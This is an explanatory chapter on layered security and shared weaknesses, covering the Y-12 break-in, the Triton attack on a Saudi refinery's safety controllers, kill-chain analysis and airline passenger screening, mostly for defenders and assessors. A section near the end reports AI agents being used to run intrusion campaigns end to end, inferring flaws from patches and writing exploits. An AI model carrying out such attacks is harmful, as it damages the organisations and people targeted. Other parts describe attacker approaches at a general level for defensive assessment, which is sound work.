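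One remedy is to reduce false alarms. Whitehead and colleagues suggest sounding an alarm only if two different sensors react at nearly the same time. If each sensor gives two false alarms an hour, independently of the other, requiring both to react within the same minute reduces the total from four an hour to about one every 15 hours. But the alarm then sounds only if both sensors detect the intruder. If each detects 90% of intruders, independently, the pair detects only 81%. That loss is worth accepting if people would otherwise ignore the alarms. The sensors must respond to different things, such as vibration and electric fields, or the same gust of wind may set off both.

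A later Inspector General's report, quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system but had no comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security systems.

A month after the break-in, federal inspectors began a full inspection of the guard force. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that someone had leaked the guards' written knowledge test and its answers. An inspector had found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take the test. If the inspector had not found it, the guards' scores might have been recorded as evidence that they knew how to respond to an alarm.

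## Finding single acts that defeat several layers

At Y-12, false alarms and broken cameras weakened several layers at once, and the intruders benefited without having planned it. A more careful attacker looks for something that several layers share and attacks that. To find it first, a defender can list what each layer needs to work and look for anything that appears more than once. For the building supplier's storeroom, the power supply would appear twice, because both the lock and the alarm ran on it.

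### Six things that layers share

Suppose a hospital keeps its opioids in a room with four layers of defense. The door opens only to certain badges, a guard watches a camera, an alarm calls a security company if anyone forces the door, and a computer checks the stock against prescriptions every night. A thief who attacked the layers one at a time would need four different methods. The table lists single acts that would defeat two or more layers.

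| What the layers share | One act | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Steal the password of a manager who can issue badges, delete video and edit stock records | How many layers can someone alter with this password, key or badge? |
| Power | Open one circuit breaker | What does each layer do when its power fails, and does its backup come from somewhere else? |
| Network | Cut the cable that carries both the video and the alarm signal | Which layers can someone reach or silence from the same place? |
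| Supplier | Tamper with an update from the company that makes the lock, camera and alarm | Who makes, updates and repairs each layer and the parts inside it? |
| Staff | Bribe the supervisor who watches the camera at night and signs off the stock check | Who can switch off a layer or explain away its warnings? |
| Information | Copy the security plan, with the camera angles and the guard's breaks | Which document would help a thief past more than one layer? |

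An assessor should ask the same questions about each answer, because layers that look separate may depend on the same thing. The lock and the camera may have different passwords, but if the hospital resets both through one e-mail account, whoever controls that account controls both layers. Two backup power lines may run through the same trench, where one person could cut both.

Stolen information is the hardest of the six to notice, because an inspection would find nothing wrong after someone copied the security plan.

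The failure records used to estimate a beta factor don't show how many people can reach a breaker that several layers depend on. An assessor learns more by comparing how hard it is to open that breaker with how hard it is to defeat the layers separately.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use a formal procedure called layer of protection analysis to decide when a layer counts. It has become more popular since a 2001 book set it out, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*. The analyst picks one event that could start an accident, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand (its miss rate). *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, notes that the multiplication is valid only if all the events are independent.

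The estimates are deliberately rough, usually to the nearest power of ten. A typical layer gets credit for a tenfold reduction in risk, and one that fails only once in a hundred demands gets credit for a hundredfold reduction. For a layer to get credit, the default checklist in GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a software manual, requires it to be available at least 90% of the time, to act against the specific hazard, and to be testable. The failure that starts the accident must not also disable the layer.

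AIChE lists seven core attributes of a protection layer, including independence, reliability and access security, which means control over who can reach the layer and change it. Another is functionality, which Primatech explains as responding effectively in the time available, even when other layers have failed.

Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling about once in ten years. Three layers can still prevent an explosion. An operator can respond to a high-temperature alarm, an automatic system can shut the reactor down, and a relief valve can vent the pressure. Each fails one time in ten, so all three fail in one out of every thousand cooling losses. An explosion should therefore happen about once in 10,000 years.

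Suppose an intruder takes over the computer that engineers use to program both the alarm and the shutdown system, and uses it to turn both off. Only the relief valve is left, so the chance of an explosion when the cooling fails is one in ten. The intruder may also be able to stop the cooling pump, and then the once-in-ten-years figure no longer applies either.

Such attacks can be rare and still account for much of the risk. If an intruder of this kind caused 1% of cooling losses, those cases would lead to about as many explosions as the other 99%.

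An analyst could follow the procedure and miss the shared computer. No ordinary fault in the cooling pump affects the alarm or the shutdown system, and a fault in one does not break the other, so both seem to deserve credit as independent layers. The analyst will find the computer only by taking access security as seriously as independence and asking who can change each layer as well as what can break it.

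### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which automatically shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. An investigator quoted by E&E News said that, at worst, the attack could have released toxic hydrogen sulfide and caused explosions.

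Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the intrusion from public reports. The intruders got into the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. With a stolen administrator's login, they moved to a workstation in the plant's control system, from which they could reach the safety controllers. They installed malicious software, later named Triton, that could change how the controllers behaved. According to E&E News, it could overwrite only controllers left in "program" mode, the setting engineers use to make changes.

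The safety controllers were supposed to protect the plant if the ordinary control system failed or was misused. But the intruders had reached both systems, so they might have been able to create a dangerous condition and also prevent the safety shutdown. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal. One of the four, a programmer at a Russian defense research institute, is charged over this attack.

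The intruders were eventually discovered because their malware malfunctioned. On June 2 it accidentally shut down one controller, which halted the refinery for a week. Schneider Electric's engineers examined the controller and found nothing very unusual, and the plant attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

On August 4, six controllers shut the plant down again. Each had redundant processors that checked one another's code, and when the check failed, the controllers brought the plant to a safe state, as designed. This time, engineers searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. The plant stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

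The controllers' fail-safe design protected the plant only because a bug in the malware triggered it, so the incident should not count as a success for layered defense. Had the malware worked as intended, the first sign of trouble might have been an emergency in which the safety system did nothing.

Schneider Electric released a corrected controller in June 2018. In *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the FBI warned that some plants were still using older versions. It advised owners to isolate safety systems from other networks, keep the controllers in locked cabinets, and display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

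Regulators and standards bodies have also tightened their rules, an effort that began before Triton. Cusimano and Gale's *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* explains that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants, already required a security risk assessment. In Saudi Arabia, the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Operational Technology Cybersecurity Controls* (2022) required critical plants to include cyber risks in their process hazard analysis, the study in which engineers work out what could go wrong. The *Guide to Essential Cybersecurity Controls (ECC) Implementation* instructs Saudi organizations to isolate safety systems from engineering workstations, other industrial systems and other networks.

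Germany published a technical rule on cybersecurity for safety-related measurement and control equipment, the Ausschuss für Betriebssicherheit's *Cybersicherheit für sicherheitsrelevante Mess-, Steuer- und Regeleinrichtungen* (2022). TÜV NORD's plain-language summary, *Einfache Zusammenfassung der TRBS 1115-1* (2024), suggests that owners first ask whether they need to network their safety equipment at all.

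The International Society of Automation's *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017) was in print when the attack happened, and the society replaced it in 2024. According to Bassett's (2025) summary of the newer guidance in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, traditional hazard analysis often leaves out cyberattacks, which are not random and can cause several hazards at once. A procedure that considers one starting event at a time is poorly suited to such attacks.

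### Insiders and suppliers

For a while, investigators could not rule out an insider in the August shutdown, since an outsider with an administrator's login can do whatever the administrator can.

Real insiders may also be able to see how the search for them is going. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, volunteered to spy for Moscow and did so on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The bureau's vetting, locked files and spy-catchers should have been separate obstacles for a foreign service, but Hanssen had passed the vetting, could open many of the files, and worked among the spy-catchers. He also searched the bureau's computerized case records for signs that anyone suspected him.

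A compromised supplier can give an attacker similar reach into many sites. In a separate case, the Department of Justice charged three officers of Russia's security service over a campaign against energy companies. It alleges that between 2012 and 2014 they broke into companies that make industrial control systems and hid malware inside genuine software updates. They allegedly infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods. Customers who installed every update promptly, as security advisers recommend, would have been among the first to install the malware.

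The campaign later targeted engineers and energy companies directly. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners, reports that the intruders took layout diagrams and documents about vendors and control systems. With these, they could plan how to get past several layers before testing any of them.

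### How the remedies become shared

The first remedy is separation. In the Russian campaign, intruders got into the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, but those computers were not directly connected to control equipment. A spring-operated relief valve is more separate still, because nobody can reprogram it. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that mechanical safety devices limit the damage an intruder can do through a compromised controller.

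People still have to cross an air gap. Engineers bring updates on a USB drive, or a contractor plugs the same laptop into the control network in the morning and the safety network in the afternoon, so the laptop links the two. The FBI advises scanning every drive before use and never connecting a safety workstation to any other network. If the plant scans all its drives on one machine, an attacker has a reason to target that machine.

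Buying from different suppliers helps only in some arrangements. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that receives each sensor reading over three encrypted channels and follows the majority. An attacker must break two channels to forge a reading but only one to read the data. Suppose that one in ten of the many encryption products on the market has a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about. If the designer picks products at random, their formulas give these results:

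| Suppliers across the three channels | Attacker can forge readings | Attacker can read data |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 10% | 19% |
| Three | 2.8% | 27.1% |

A second supplier does not reduce the risk of forgery, because one of the two must provide two of the three channels, and a flaw in that supplier's product is enough to forge data. A third supplier cuts the risk of forgery sharply but makes the data easier to steal. If more than half the products were flawed, a third supplier would make forgery more likely too.

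Giving each channel its own encryption key is often cheaper. Gashi and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can search a tenth of the possible keys has a 10% chance of finding a key that all three channels share, but only about a 0.5% chance of finding two separate keys. If the attacker can search nearly all of them, separate keys add little protection.

Different brand names do not guarantee different products. If three suppliers buy the same chip from one manufacturer, all three products share any flaw in that chip, which is the situation in the first row of the table. Gashi and colleagues recommend looking for evidence that the products use different algorithms and designs. They also suggest using different couriers and warehouses where someone might tamper with or study the chips in transit.

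A two-person rule requires two people to be present, or to approve, before anyone does something dangerous. Suppose two of a site's 400 employees would help a thief. If a computer picks pairs at random, it has a one in 79,800 chance of picking those two, but if employees can swap shifts, the two can arrange to work together. The rule also fails if one person holds both keys, or if the second person signs without looking because the first is the boss.

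Requiring a code as well as a password failed for a similar reason at Petro Rabigh. After the discovery, the security team changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message. E&E News reports that the intruders, who were already inside the company's network, changed the phone numbers listed for certain accounts so that the codes came to them. The company kept the phone numbers on a network that the intruders controlled, so the code was not an independent check.

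## Detecting an intrusion at each step of the kill chain

The intruders at Petro Rabigh went unnoticed for about three months, although every step they took gave someone a chance to spot them. Defenders can use kill-chain analysis to list such opportunities in advance and check whether anyone is watching for each one.

The kill chain was first used to plan attacks. In 1996, General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the United States Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial slogan, to which people later added "engage" and "assess." The Air Force came to call the full sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) the kill chain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing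 the Kill Chain* says the service wanted to speed it up because enemies had learned to hide tanks under trees and keep moving. An enemy who stayed hidden broke the chain. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the intruder has to complete the chain and the network's owner tries to break it.

Before the kill chain model, most network defenders treated attacks much as engineers treat accidents. *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024), a critical history of the model, describes an early consensus that viruses struck at random, hitting any machine with a flaw they could exploit. Defenders fixed flaws and installed antivirus software, which worked less well once intruders began choosing their victims and tailoring e-mails to them.

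### Seven steps and the defenses against them

Hutchins and colleagues matched each step of an intrusion with tools that could detect it and tools that could block or hinder it. The table simplifies their matrix.

| Step | What the intruder does | Ways to detect it | Ways to block or hinder it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | Records of website visits | Firewall |
| Weaponization | Hides malicious code in an ordinary-looking file | Network intrusion detector | Network intrusion blocker |
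| Delivery | Sends the file by e-mail, website or USB drive | Alert user | Web filter, antivirus, delay queue |
| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw or a person's mistake to run the code | Detector on the computer | Software patch, memory protection |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor for lasting access | Detector on the computer | Confining the program, antivirus |
| Command and control | Connects the backdoor to a server the intruder runs | Network intrusion detector | Firewall, network intrusion blocker, slowing or redirecting the connection |
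| Actions on objectives | Steals or alters data, or moves to another computer | Activity log | Bandwidth limits, decoy system |

Weaponization happens on the intruder's computer, but it leaves traces in the delivered file, such as the way the intruder encrypted the code. The original matrix sorts defenses by six actions from military doctrine (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy) but lists none under "destroy".

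Five tools in the kill chain matrix appear at two steps each, and only five kinds of detector cover the seven steps, although Hutchins and colleagues equated a complete matrix with resilience. If each detector misses half of all intruders and detection at each step is independent, one intruder in 128 would pass all seven steps unnoticed. If an intruder who evades a detector once always evades it again, the figure is one in 32.

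### Three e-mails in March 2009

The paper's main evidence is a series of intrusion attempts against Lockheed Martin itself. On March 3, 2009, the company's incident response team detected a suspicious e-mail about an aerospace institute's technical committees, sent to five people who had all received similar malicious e-mails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. Opening it would have installed a backdoor while displaying a harmless form. The form was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, so the analysts could see where the intruders had done some of their research.

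The next day, the same sender e-mailed other people about a missile defense conference. The PDF contained the same malicious code, but the message came through a different Internet address, which the analysts recorded.

The third e-mail, on March 23, looked unrelated because it had a new sender, a blank body and the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup." The attached PowerPoint file used a flaw unknown to Microsoft and the defenders, which Microsoft did not patch for another seven weeks. But the intruders had sent the e-mail through the address they used on March 4, so the defenders stopped it at delivery.

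| Feature | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | First | First | New |
| Internet address used for sending | First | New | Same as March 4 |
| Software flaw | Adobe, known | Adobe, known | PowerPoint, unknown |
| Encryption of the hidden code | First key | First key | Same method, new key |
| Installer and backdoor | First | First | First |
| Server the backdoor contacts | First | First | First |

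The intruders had replaced the flaw, the part hardest to defend against, but kept parts that were easier to replace and that the defenders already recognized. Even if someone had opened the file, the backdoor and the server it contacted would have been familiar to the defenders.

The defenders also had to study failed attempts. If they had deleted the March 4 e-mail, they would not have had the address that appeared again on March 23. SANS's *Security Intelligence*, an earlier account of the kill chain from a member of the Lockheed Martin team, recommends analyzing blocked attacks because a file that antivirus software has caught may still contain a new backdoor or the address of a new server.

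### How reuse changes the odds

Reuse makes an intruder's attempts depend on one another. Suppose an intruder makes ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the defenders learn enough from the first failure to cut each later attempt's chance of success to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. If the intruder learns more than the defenders and raises each later attempt's chance to 20%, the overall chance rises to 88%.

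Attackers reuse parts of earlier attacks because replacing them takes time and money. Some parts are much harder to replace than others, and SANS advises defenders to look for those that are hardest to change. An intruder can easily invent a new sender address but has to search for another badly configured mail server to send through. Companies can also share what they learn, and the nonprofit research organization MITRE proposed a system for doing so in its 2012 paper *Advanced Analysis using the Kill-Chain*. If an intruder reuses a server against a second company, the first may already have reported it.

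None of this helps against an intruder no one has seen before. Muller argues more broadly that the kill chain gives defenders ready-made categories of threat, which shape what they regard as dangerous. An intruder who matches no recorded pattern may therefore attract less attention than a familiar one. The March 2009 case also comes from the defenders' own account, and its intruders returned to the same company within three weeks with the same backdoor. More careful intruders would have left the team less evidence.

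### When stopping one step is enough

Hutchins and colleagues wrote that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain. Suppose a defense at each of the seven steps stops 30% of the intruders who reach it, and the defenses work independently. Only about 8% of intruders get through all seven (0.7⁷), even though each defense is weak on its own. This calculation assumes that every intruder takes every step.

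Many intruders don't go through all seven steps. Someone with a stolen or guessed password can often log in without a malicious file, a software flaw or a backdoor. If that lets them skip four of the steps, 34% get through. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that weak or missing passwords and other credentials accounted for 27.2% of the entries it observed in the second half of 2025, down from 47.1% in the first half. The share that came through flaws in other companies' software rose from 2.9% to 44.5%. The figures cover only some of Google's customers, but a shift that large in six months means a defender's estimate of which steps intruders take can quickly become outdated.

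Intruders can also repeat a step. If a defense blocks 90% of tries but no one responds to the failures, an intruder who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting past it. A block therefore breaks the chain only if it has consequences for the intruder, such as being thrown out or having to buy new tools. Repetition can also help the defender. An intruder who moves from one computer to another must repeat several steps on each one, and can be caught each time if someone is watching inside the network.

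An employee with access to the data can go straight to the last step of the kill chain. Malone (2016), in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, quotes Patrick Reidy as saying that the model is excellent for outside attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats." For the last step, the Lockheed Martin matrix lists an activity log, bandwidth limits and a decoy, but nothing that denies access.

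Finally, an intruder may be hard to detect at every step for the same reason. SANS notes that reconnaissance often looks just like normal browsing, and an intruder who logs in as an employee and uses the company's own software can look normal at the later steps as well. Suppose half of all intruders are noisy, with a 40% chance of detection at each step, and half are quiet, with a 2% chance. The average detection rate at each step is 21%, so a defender who treats the steps as independent would conclude that 19% of intruders pass all seven unnoticed. In fact 45% do, because 87% of the quiet intruders and 3% of the noisy ones get through. An extra detector that looks for the same kind of noise would catch almost none of the quiet intruders.

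Detection also has to come early enough for someone to stop the intrusion. An activity log that reveals a theft after the data is gone can only help defenders against the next attempt.

### ATT&CK and the unified kill chain

SANS warned that the steps of the kill chain can overlap or change order, and later models dropped some of the original assumptions. According to Muller, MITRE released ATT&CK in 2015, and this catalog of attackers' methods is now the industry standard. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. ATT&CK groups specific techniques under the goals they serve, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Microsoft says the catalog draws on real attacks and uses stages similar to those of the kill chain, but in no fixed order.

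The catalog, unlike a seven-row matrix, shows that each step is like an OR gate in an attack tree, where any one technique is enough. If intruders have ten ways to steal a password and a company can detect nine, it has covered 90% of the techniques, but an intruder who knows which one is missing faces no defense at that step. Security teams often use ATT&CK to mark which techniques they can detect. These marks are a good guide to gaps, but they don't give the probability that an intruder will get through.

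Paul Pols combined the two approaches in the unified kill chain, which grew out of his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. Fancy Bear is a Russian hacking group. The model has 18 stages and gives more attention to what happens after the first break-in. The extra stages help defenders plan where to look, but an intruder may need only some of them, so it would be a mistake to multiply 18 miss rates together.

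### Intrusions run by AI agents

At the end of 2025, attackers were using AI mainly to speed up particular steps, such as researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026). During 2026, some handed much more of the chain to AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

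In November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first intrusion campaign that AI ran from beginning to end. The system compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). In the matrix, patching denies exploitation, but such a system can infer the flaw from any published patch, so anyone slow to install the patch is exposed. Attackers are also exploiting more unknown flaws. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

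The defenders at Lockheed Martin had 19 days between the second e-mail and the third to study their findings. In a six-hour campaign, they would need to extract and block the sending address almost immediately. Repeating an attack has also become cheaper. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports a campaign against more than 1,200 websites in which some successful break-ins cost about $50. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organizations in 11 countries. An attacker at that scale can accept a high failure rate at every step, and can abandon a tool that defenders recognize if an agent can write another for a few dollars.

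So far, the agents have also left evidence that defenders can find. Google's analysts said the automated tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found campaigns that used standard tools and left distinctive marks. Some groups use the same freely available attack software, so learning to recognize it from one group may help a defender catch others. But an operator can tell the agents to work slowly to avoid detection. Investigators can also describe only the campaigns that someone noticed, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

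## Estimating and testing the layers of airline passenger security

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at about 440 American airports, told government investigators in early 2009 that any one of its layers could stop a terrorist attack and that "in combination, their security value is multiplied." PBS NewsHour's *Airline Safety* (2009) quoted the claim that December, a few days after Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. He appeared to have got past every layer except his fellow passengers. Six months later Kair, the TSA's head of security operations, repeated the claim in *A layered approach to security* (2010). He also warned that the adversary is adaptive and "will engineer around static defenses."

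Few people try to blow up airliners, so analysts can't measure the security layers by counting which attempts got through, as the defenders of a computer network can with thousands of attempts. Instead, they estimate how often each layer would stop an attacker and combine the estimates. Government testers also check single layers by trying to carry forbidden items past them.

### Multiplying eighteen layers

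Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, did the multiplication that the TSA's claim implies. They considered only attacks in which an undeterred terrorist group sends a passenger with a bomb onto an American flight. Of the TSA's 21 layers, they left out five, such as hardened cockpit doors, that would not stop a bomb in the cabin. They added two obstacles not on the TSA's list: the bomb may not work, and the aircraft may survive the explosion.

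For each layer, they estimated a disruption rate, the share of attempts it would stop. They had little data, so for most layers they picked a phrase such as "probably not" (25%) or "almost certainly not" (5%) and used the matching number. Multiplying the shares of attempts that get past each stage gives the attacker's chance of success.

| Stage | Disruption rates | Share that gets past |
|---|---|---|
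| Before boarding (12 layers) | Checkpoint 30%, FBI and police 25%, intelligence 15%, nine others 1% or 5% each | 30.5% |
| In flight (4 layers) | Passengers 25%, crew 5%, armed police on board 1%, air marshals 1% | 69.8% |
| Bomb | Defective 35% of the time | 65% |
| Aircraft | Survives 50% of explosions | 50% |

The product is 6.9%, so the layers disrupt 93.1% of attempts. The last two rows account for a lot of this, because even without airport security, the bomb would fail or the aircraft would survive in about two attempts out of three. These two rates are also the best supported, since Stewart and Mueller took them from records of past bombings, while the rates for the TSA's own layers are mostly judgment.

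Stewart and Mueller then changed the rates to see how much the answer moved.

| Change | Attempts disrupted | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Every layer's rate rises by half | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Passengers stop 5% instead of 25% | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| Checkpoint stops 5% instead of 30% | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| Checkpoint stops nobody | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| An airport employee helps the attacker | 88.3% | 11.7% |
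| The attacker reaches the airport undetected | 88.0% | 12.0% |

The paper concludes that the result is robust, and the middle column appears to support this. In the right-hand column, however, an attacker who reaches the airport undetected succeeds 74% more often than before. Both columns express the same results, but the right-hand column is more useful for estimating how many aircraft the country might lose.

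The history of attacks can't show whether 93% is correct. Since 2001, two men have tried to bomb flights bound for the United States with devices they carried aboard, and both failed. If the true disruption rate were only 22%, two attempts would still both fail about one time in twenty.

### Whether the layers miss the same attackers

Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that they treat the layers as independent. They think this is nearly right, because the checkpoint and bomb-sniffing dogs work equally well whether or not an air marshal is on the plane. They concede one likely exception, that passengers who know a marshal is aboard may be slower to tackle a bomber. As for any other exceptions, they point out that doubling or halving the rates has little effect on the total.

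They are probably right that one layer seldom changes how another behaves. But layers can miss the same attackers without affecting one another, just as Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that failed on the same inputs without discussing them. Several pre-boarding layers depend on someone having already connected the passenger's name with terrorism. Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in *TSA* that intelligence agencies did not know of 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, and that Al Qaeda recruited many of them for that reason. Some parts of the intelligence community did know about Abdulmutallab, but officials never put him on the no-fly list.

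A group that recruits people with no record can weaken five of the twelve pre-boarding layers (intelligence, foreign partners, border officers, the FBI and the no-fly list) at once. If all five failed completely, the attacker's chance would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%.

Doubling or halving the rates does not test for this kind of overlap. Suppose Stewart and Mueller's twelve pre-boarding rates are all correct, but the layers tend to stop the same clumsy plotters. In the extreme case, the checkpoint stops 30% of attackers, and that 30% includes everyone the other eleven layers would stop. Then 70% of attackers get aboard instead of 30.5%, and an attack's chance of success is 15.9%.

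Stewart and Mueller do not report what would happen if all twelve pre-boarding layers failed together. Multiplying their rates for the remaining layers (0.698 × 0.65 × 0.5) gives the attacker a 22.7% chance of success, up from 7%. The twelve layers therefore cut the risk by more than two thirds if they are independent, but hardly at all against an attacker prepared for every one of them.

They have a good argument that such preparation can make other layers more effective. A bomb small enough to evade the checkpoint is harder to make powerful enough to destroy an aircraft. In their example, a group tricks an innocent traveler into carrying the bomb. This defeats the layers that look for suspicious people, and the share of attempts disrupted falls to 88.6%. But a bomb that its carrier doesn't know about is harder to set off. If the chance that it fails rises from 35% to 50%, the share disrupted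 recovers to 91.2%. This is negative covariance, which Littlewood and his colleagues saw no way to justify assuming for software. Here there is at least a physical reason to expect it, though the size of the effect is a guess.

### Insiders at the airport

The same trade-off gives less protection if an employee can carry the bomb around the checkpoint. In a 2016 attack on a Somali airliner, an airport worker handed the bomb to a passenger who had already passed through security, though the aircraft survived. Stewart and Mueller model this case by assuming that five airport layers, including the checkpoint and the dogs, stop nothing, and by adding random employee screening that stops 5% of such attacks. Their published result of 88.3% seems to leave out the employee screening, since including it gives 88.9%. If airports screened every worker as thoroughly as they screen passengers, the figure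 would be 91.8%.

Audits suggest that the checks on employees have been weak. In 2015, Roth's office had the National Counterterrorism Center compare more than 900,000 airport workers with its records and found 73 people with terrorism-related codes who held active credentials. Being in a database doesn't make someone a terrorist, but the TSA could not check these workers further because it did not know about their codes. An interagency policy had kept it from seeing all of them.

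Bumgardner (2019) told Congress in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* that inspectors had tested access to secure areas at nine airports and found human and procedural weaknesses. The problem has continued. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors found failures to enforce the rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them.

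### Six ways to adapt

Brian Jackson and Tom LaTourrette, researchers at the RAND Corporation, published a study of layered security against adaptive attackers in 2015. Stewart and Mueller list the six strategies it identifies. An attacker can

- choose another target or location
- choose another tactic
- hide from the defense or deceive it
- avoid the defense at the target
- attack the defense directly
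- absorb its effects, for example by sending more people than it can stop.

The trick with the innocent traveler is a form of deception, and the airport worker helps the attacker avoid a defense. Stewart and Mueller doubt that any such change could dramatically improve the odds of bombing an airliner, and they think the most sensible adaptation would be to attack something else. This may help explain why nobody has tried to bomb an airliner at an American airport for decades. If so, airline passengers are safer, but some of the risk has moved to other targets, as in the example of the harbor and the tunnel.

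Their calculation is harder to adapt to an attacker who switches tactics, because the 93.1% figure applies only to a bomb that a passenger carries aboard. A different tactic needs a new list of layers with new rates. Bruce Schneier told PBS that Abdulmutallab, for example, "chose his tactic because we weren't looking for it."

Layers can also interfere with each other. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), which summarizes an earlier report by Jackson, LaTourrette and others, says that some layers reinforce one another while others provide less security together than they would separately. For example, officers at checkpoints watch passengers for signs of stress, but the checkpoint itself makes many innocent people tense, which hides the signs the officers are looking for. Stewart and Mueller are right that air marshals don't affect dogs, but checkpoints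 do affect the passengers whom behavior officers watch.

### September 2001

The hijackers of September 11, 2001, faced several layers of security that mostly did what their rules required. A computer system called CAPS chose some passengers for extra attention at check-in. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a class at MIT, reports that being chosen affected only a passenger's checked bags, which staff then scanned for explosives. The designers expected terrorists to put bombs in their luggage. CAPS chose nine of the nineteen hijackers, but choosing all nineteen would have made no difference, because their plan did not depend on anything in a suitcase.

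The usual advice on board was to cooperate with hijackers. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, explains that people expected hijackers to make demands, not to use the aircraft as a weapon. Crews and passengers who followed the advice gave these hijackers the time they needed.

The checkpoints are a less clear example. Chakrabarti and Strauss write that the hijackers smuggled box cutters and razor blades through them, which sounds more like screeners missing the items than a rule working as intended.

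The rules for baggage and for behavior during a hijacking were made by different people for different purposes, but they shared an assumption about what attackers wanted. A group that was willing to die and wanted the aircraft itself defeated both. The attack could succeed even if staff followed the rules, so testing their compliance would not have revealed the problem. An analyst in 2000 could have accurately measured both layers against the hijackers and bombers of the previous thirty years, multiplied the results correctly, and still gotten the wrong answer for this plan.

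One layer, the passengers, changed within hours, when those on the fourth aircraft, United Flight 93, learned what the hijackers intended and fought back. Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since then have been stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must resist. Stewart and Mueller's 25% rate for passengers depends on that knowledge, so it would have been far too high on the morning of the attacks. They leave out the cockpit door, among other layers, because it stops a hijacker but not a bomb.

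### Probing a profile with harmless trips

After the September 11 attacks, the government extended CAPS from bags to people. Passengers it flagged might face questions, a body search or a separate line. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that this made the system easier to defeat, because passengers could tell whether it had flagged them.

They imagined a terrorist group that sends its members on ordinary flights with no weapons and no plan to do harm. The group doesn't send anyone CAPS flags again. Once it finds a member whom CAPS repeatedly fails to flag, it uses that person for the attack. This works even if the profile stays secret, because the group only needs to know whether each member is flagged.

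Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of a thorough search, and a terrorist group learns nothing useful by sending its members on trial flights. If the airport instead uses a profile to pick 6% of passengers and picks only 2% at random, the group can use trial flights to find a member the profile doesn't flag, who has only a 2% chance of a thorough search. Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that the profile is worse than random selection, even if it is quite good at recognizing terrorists.

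A profile that flags three-quarters of would-be attackers may still work well against someone acting alone. But if it judges each member of a group of ten independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 94%. If the members are very similar, for example because they all bought their tickets the same way, the profile may flag all of them or none.

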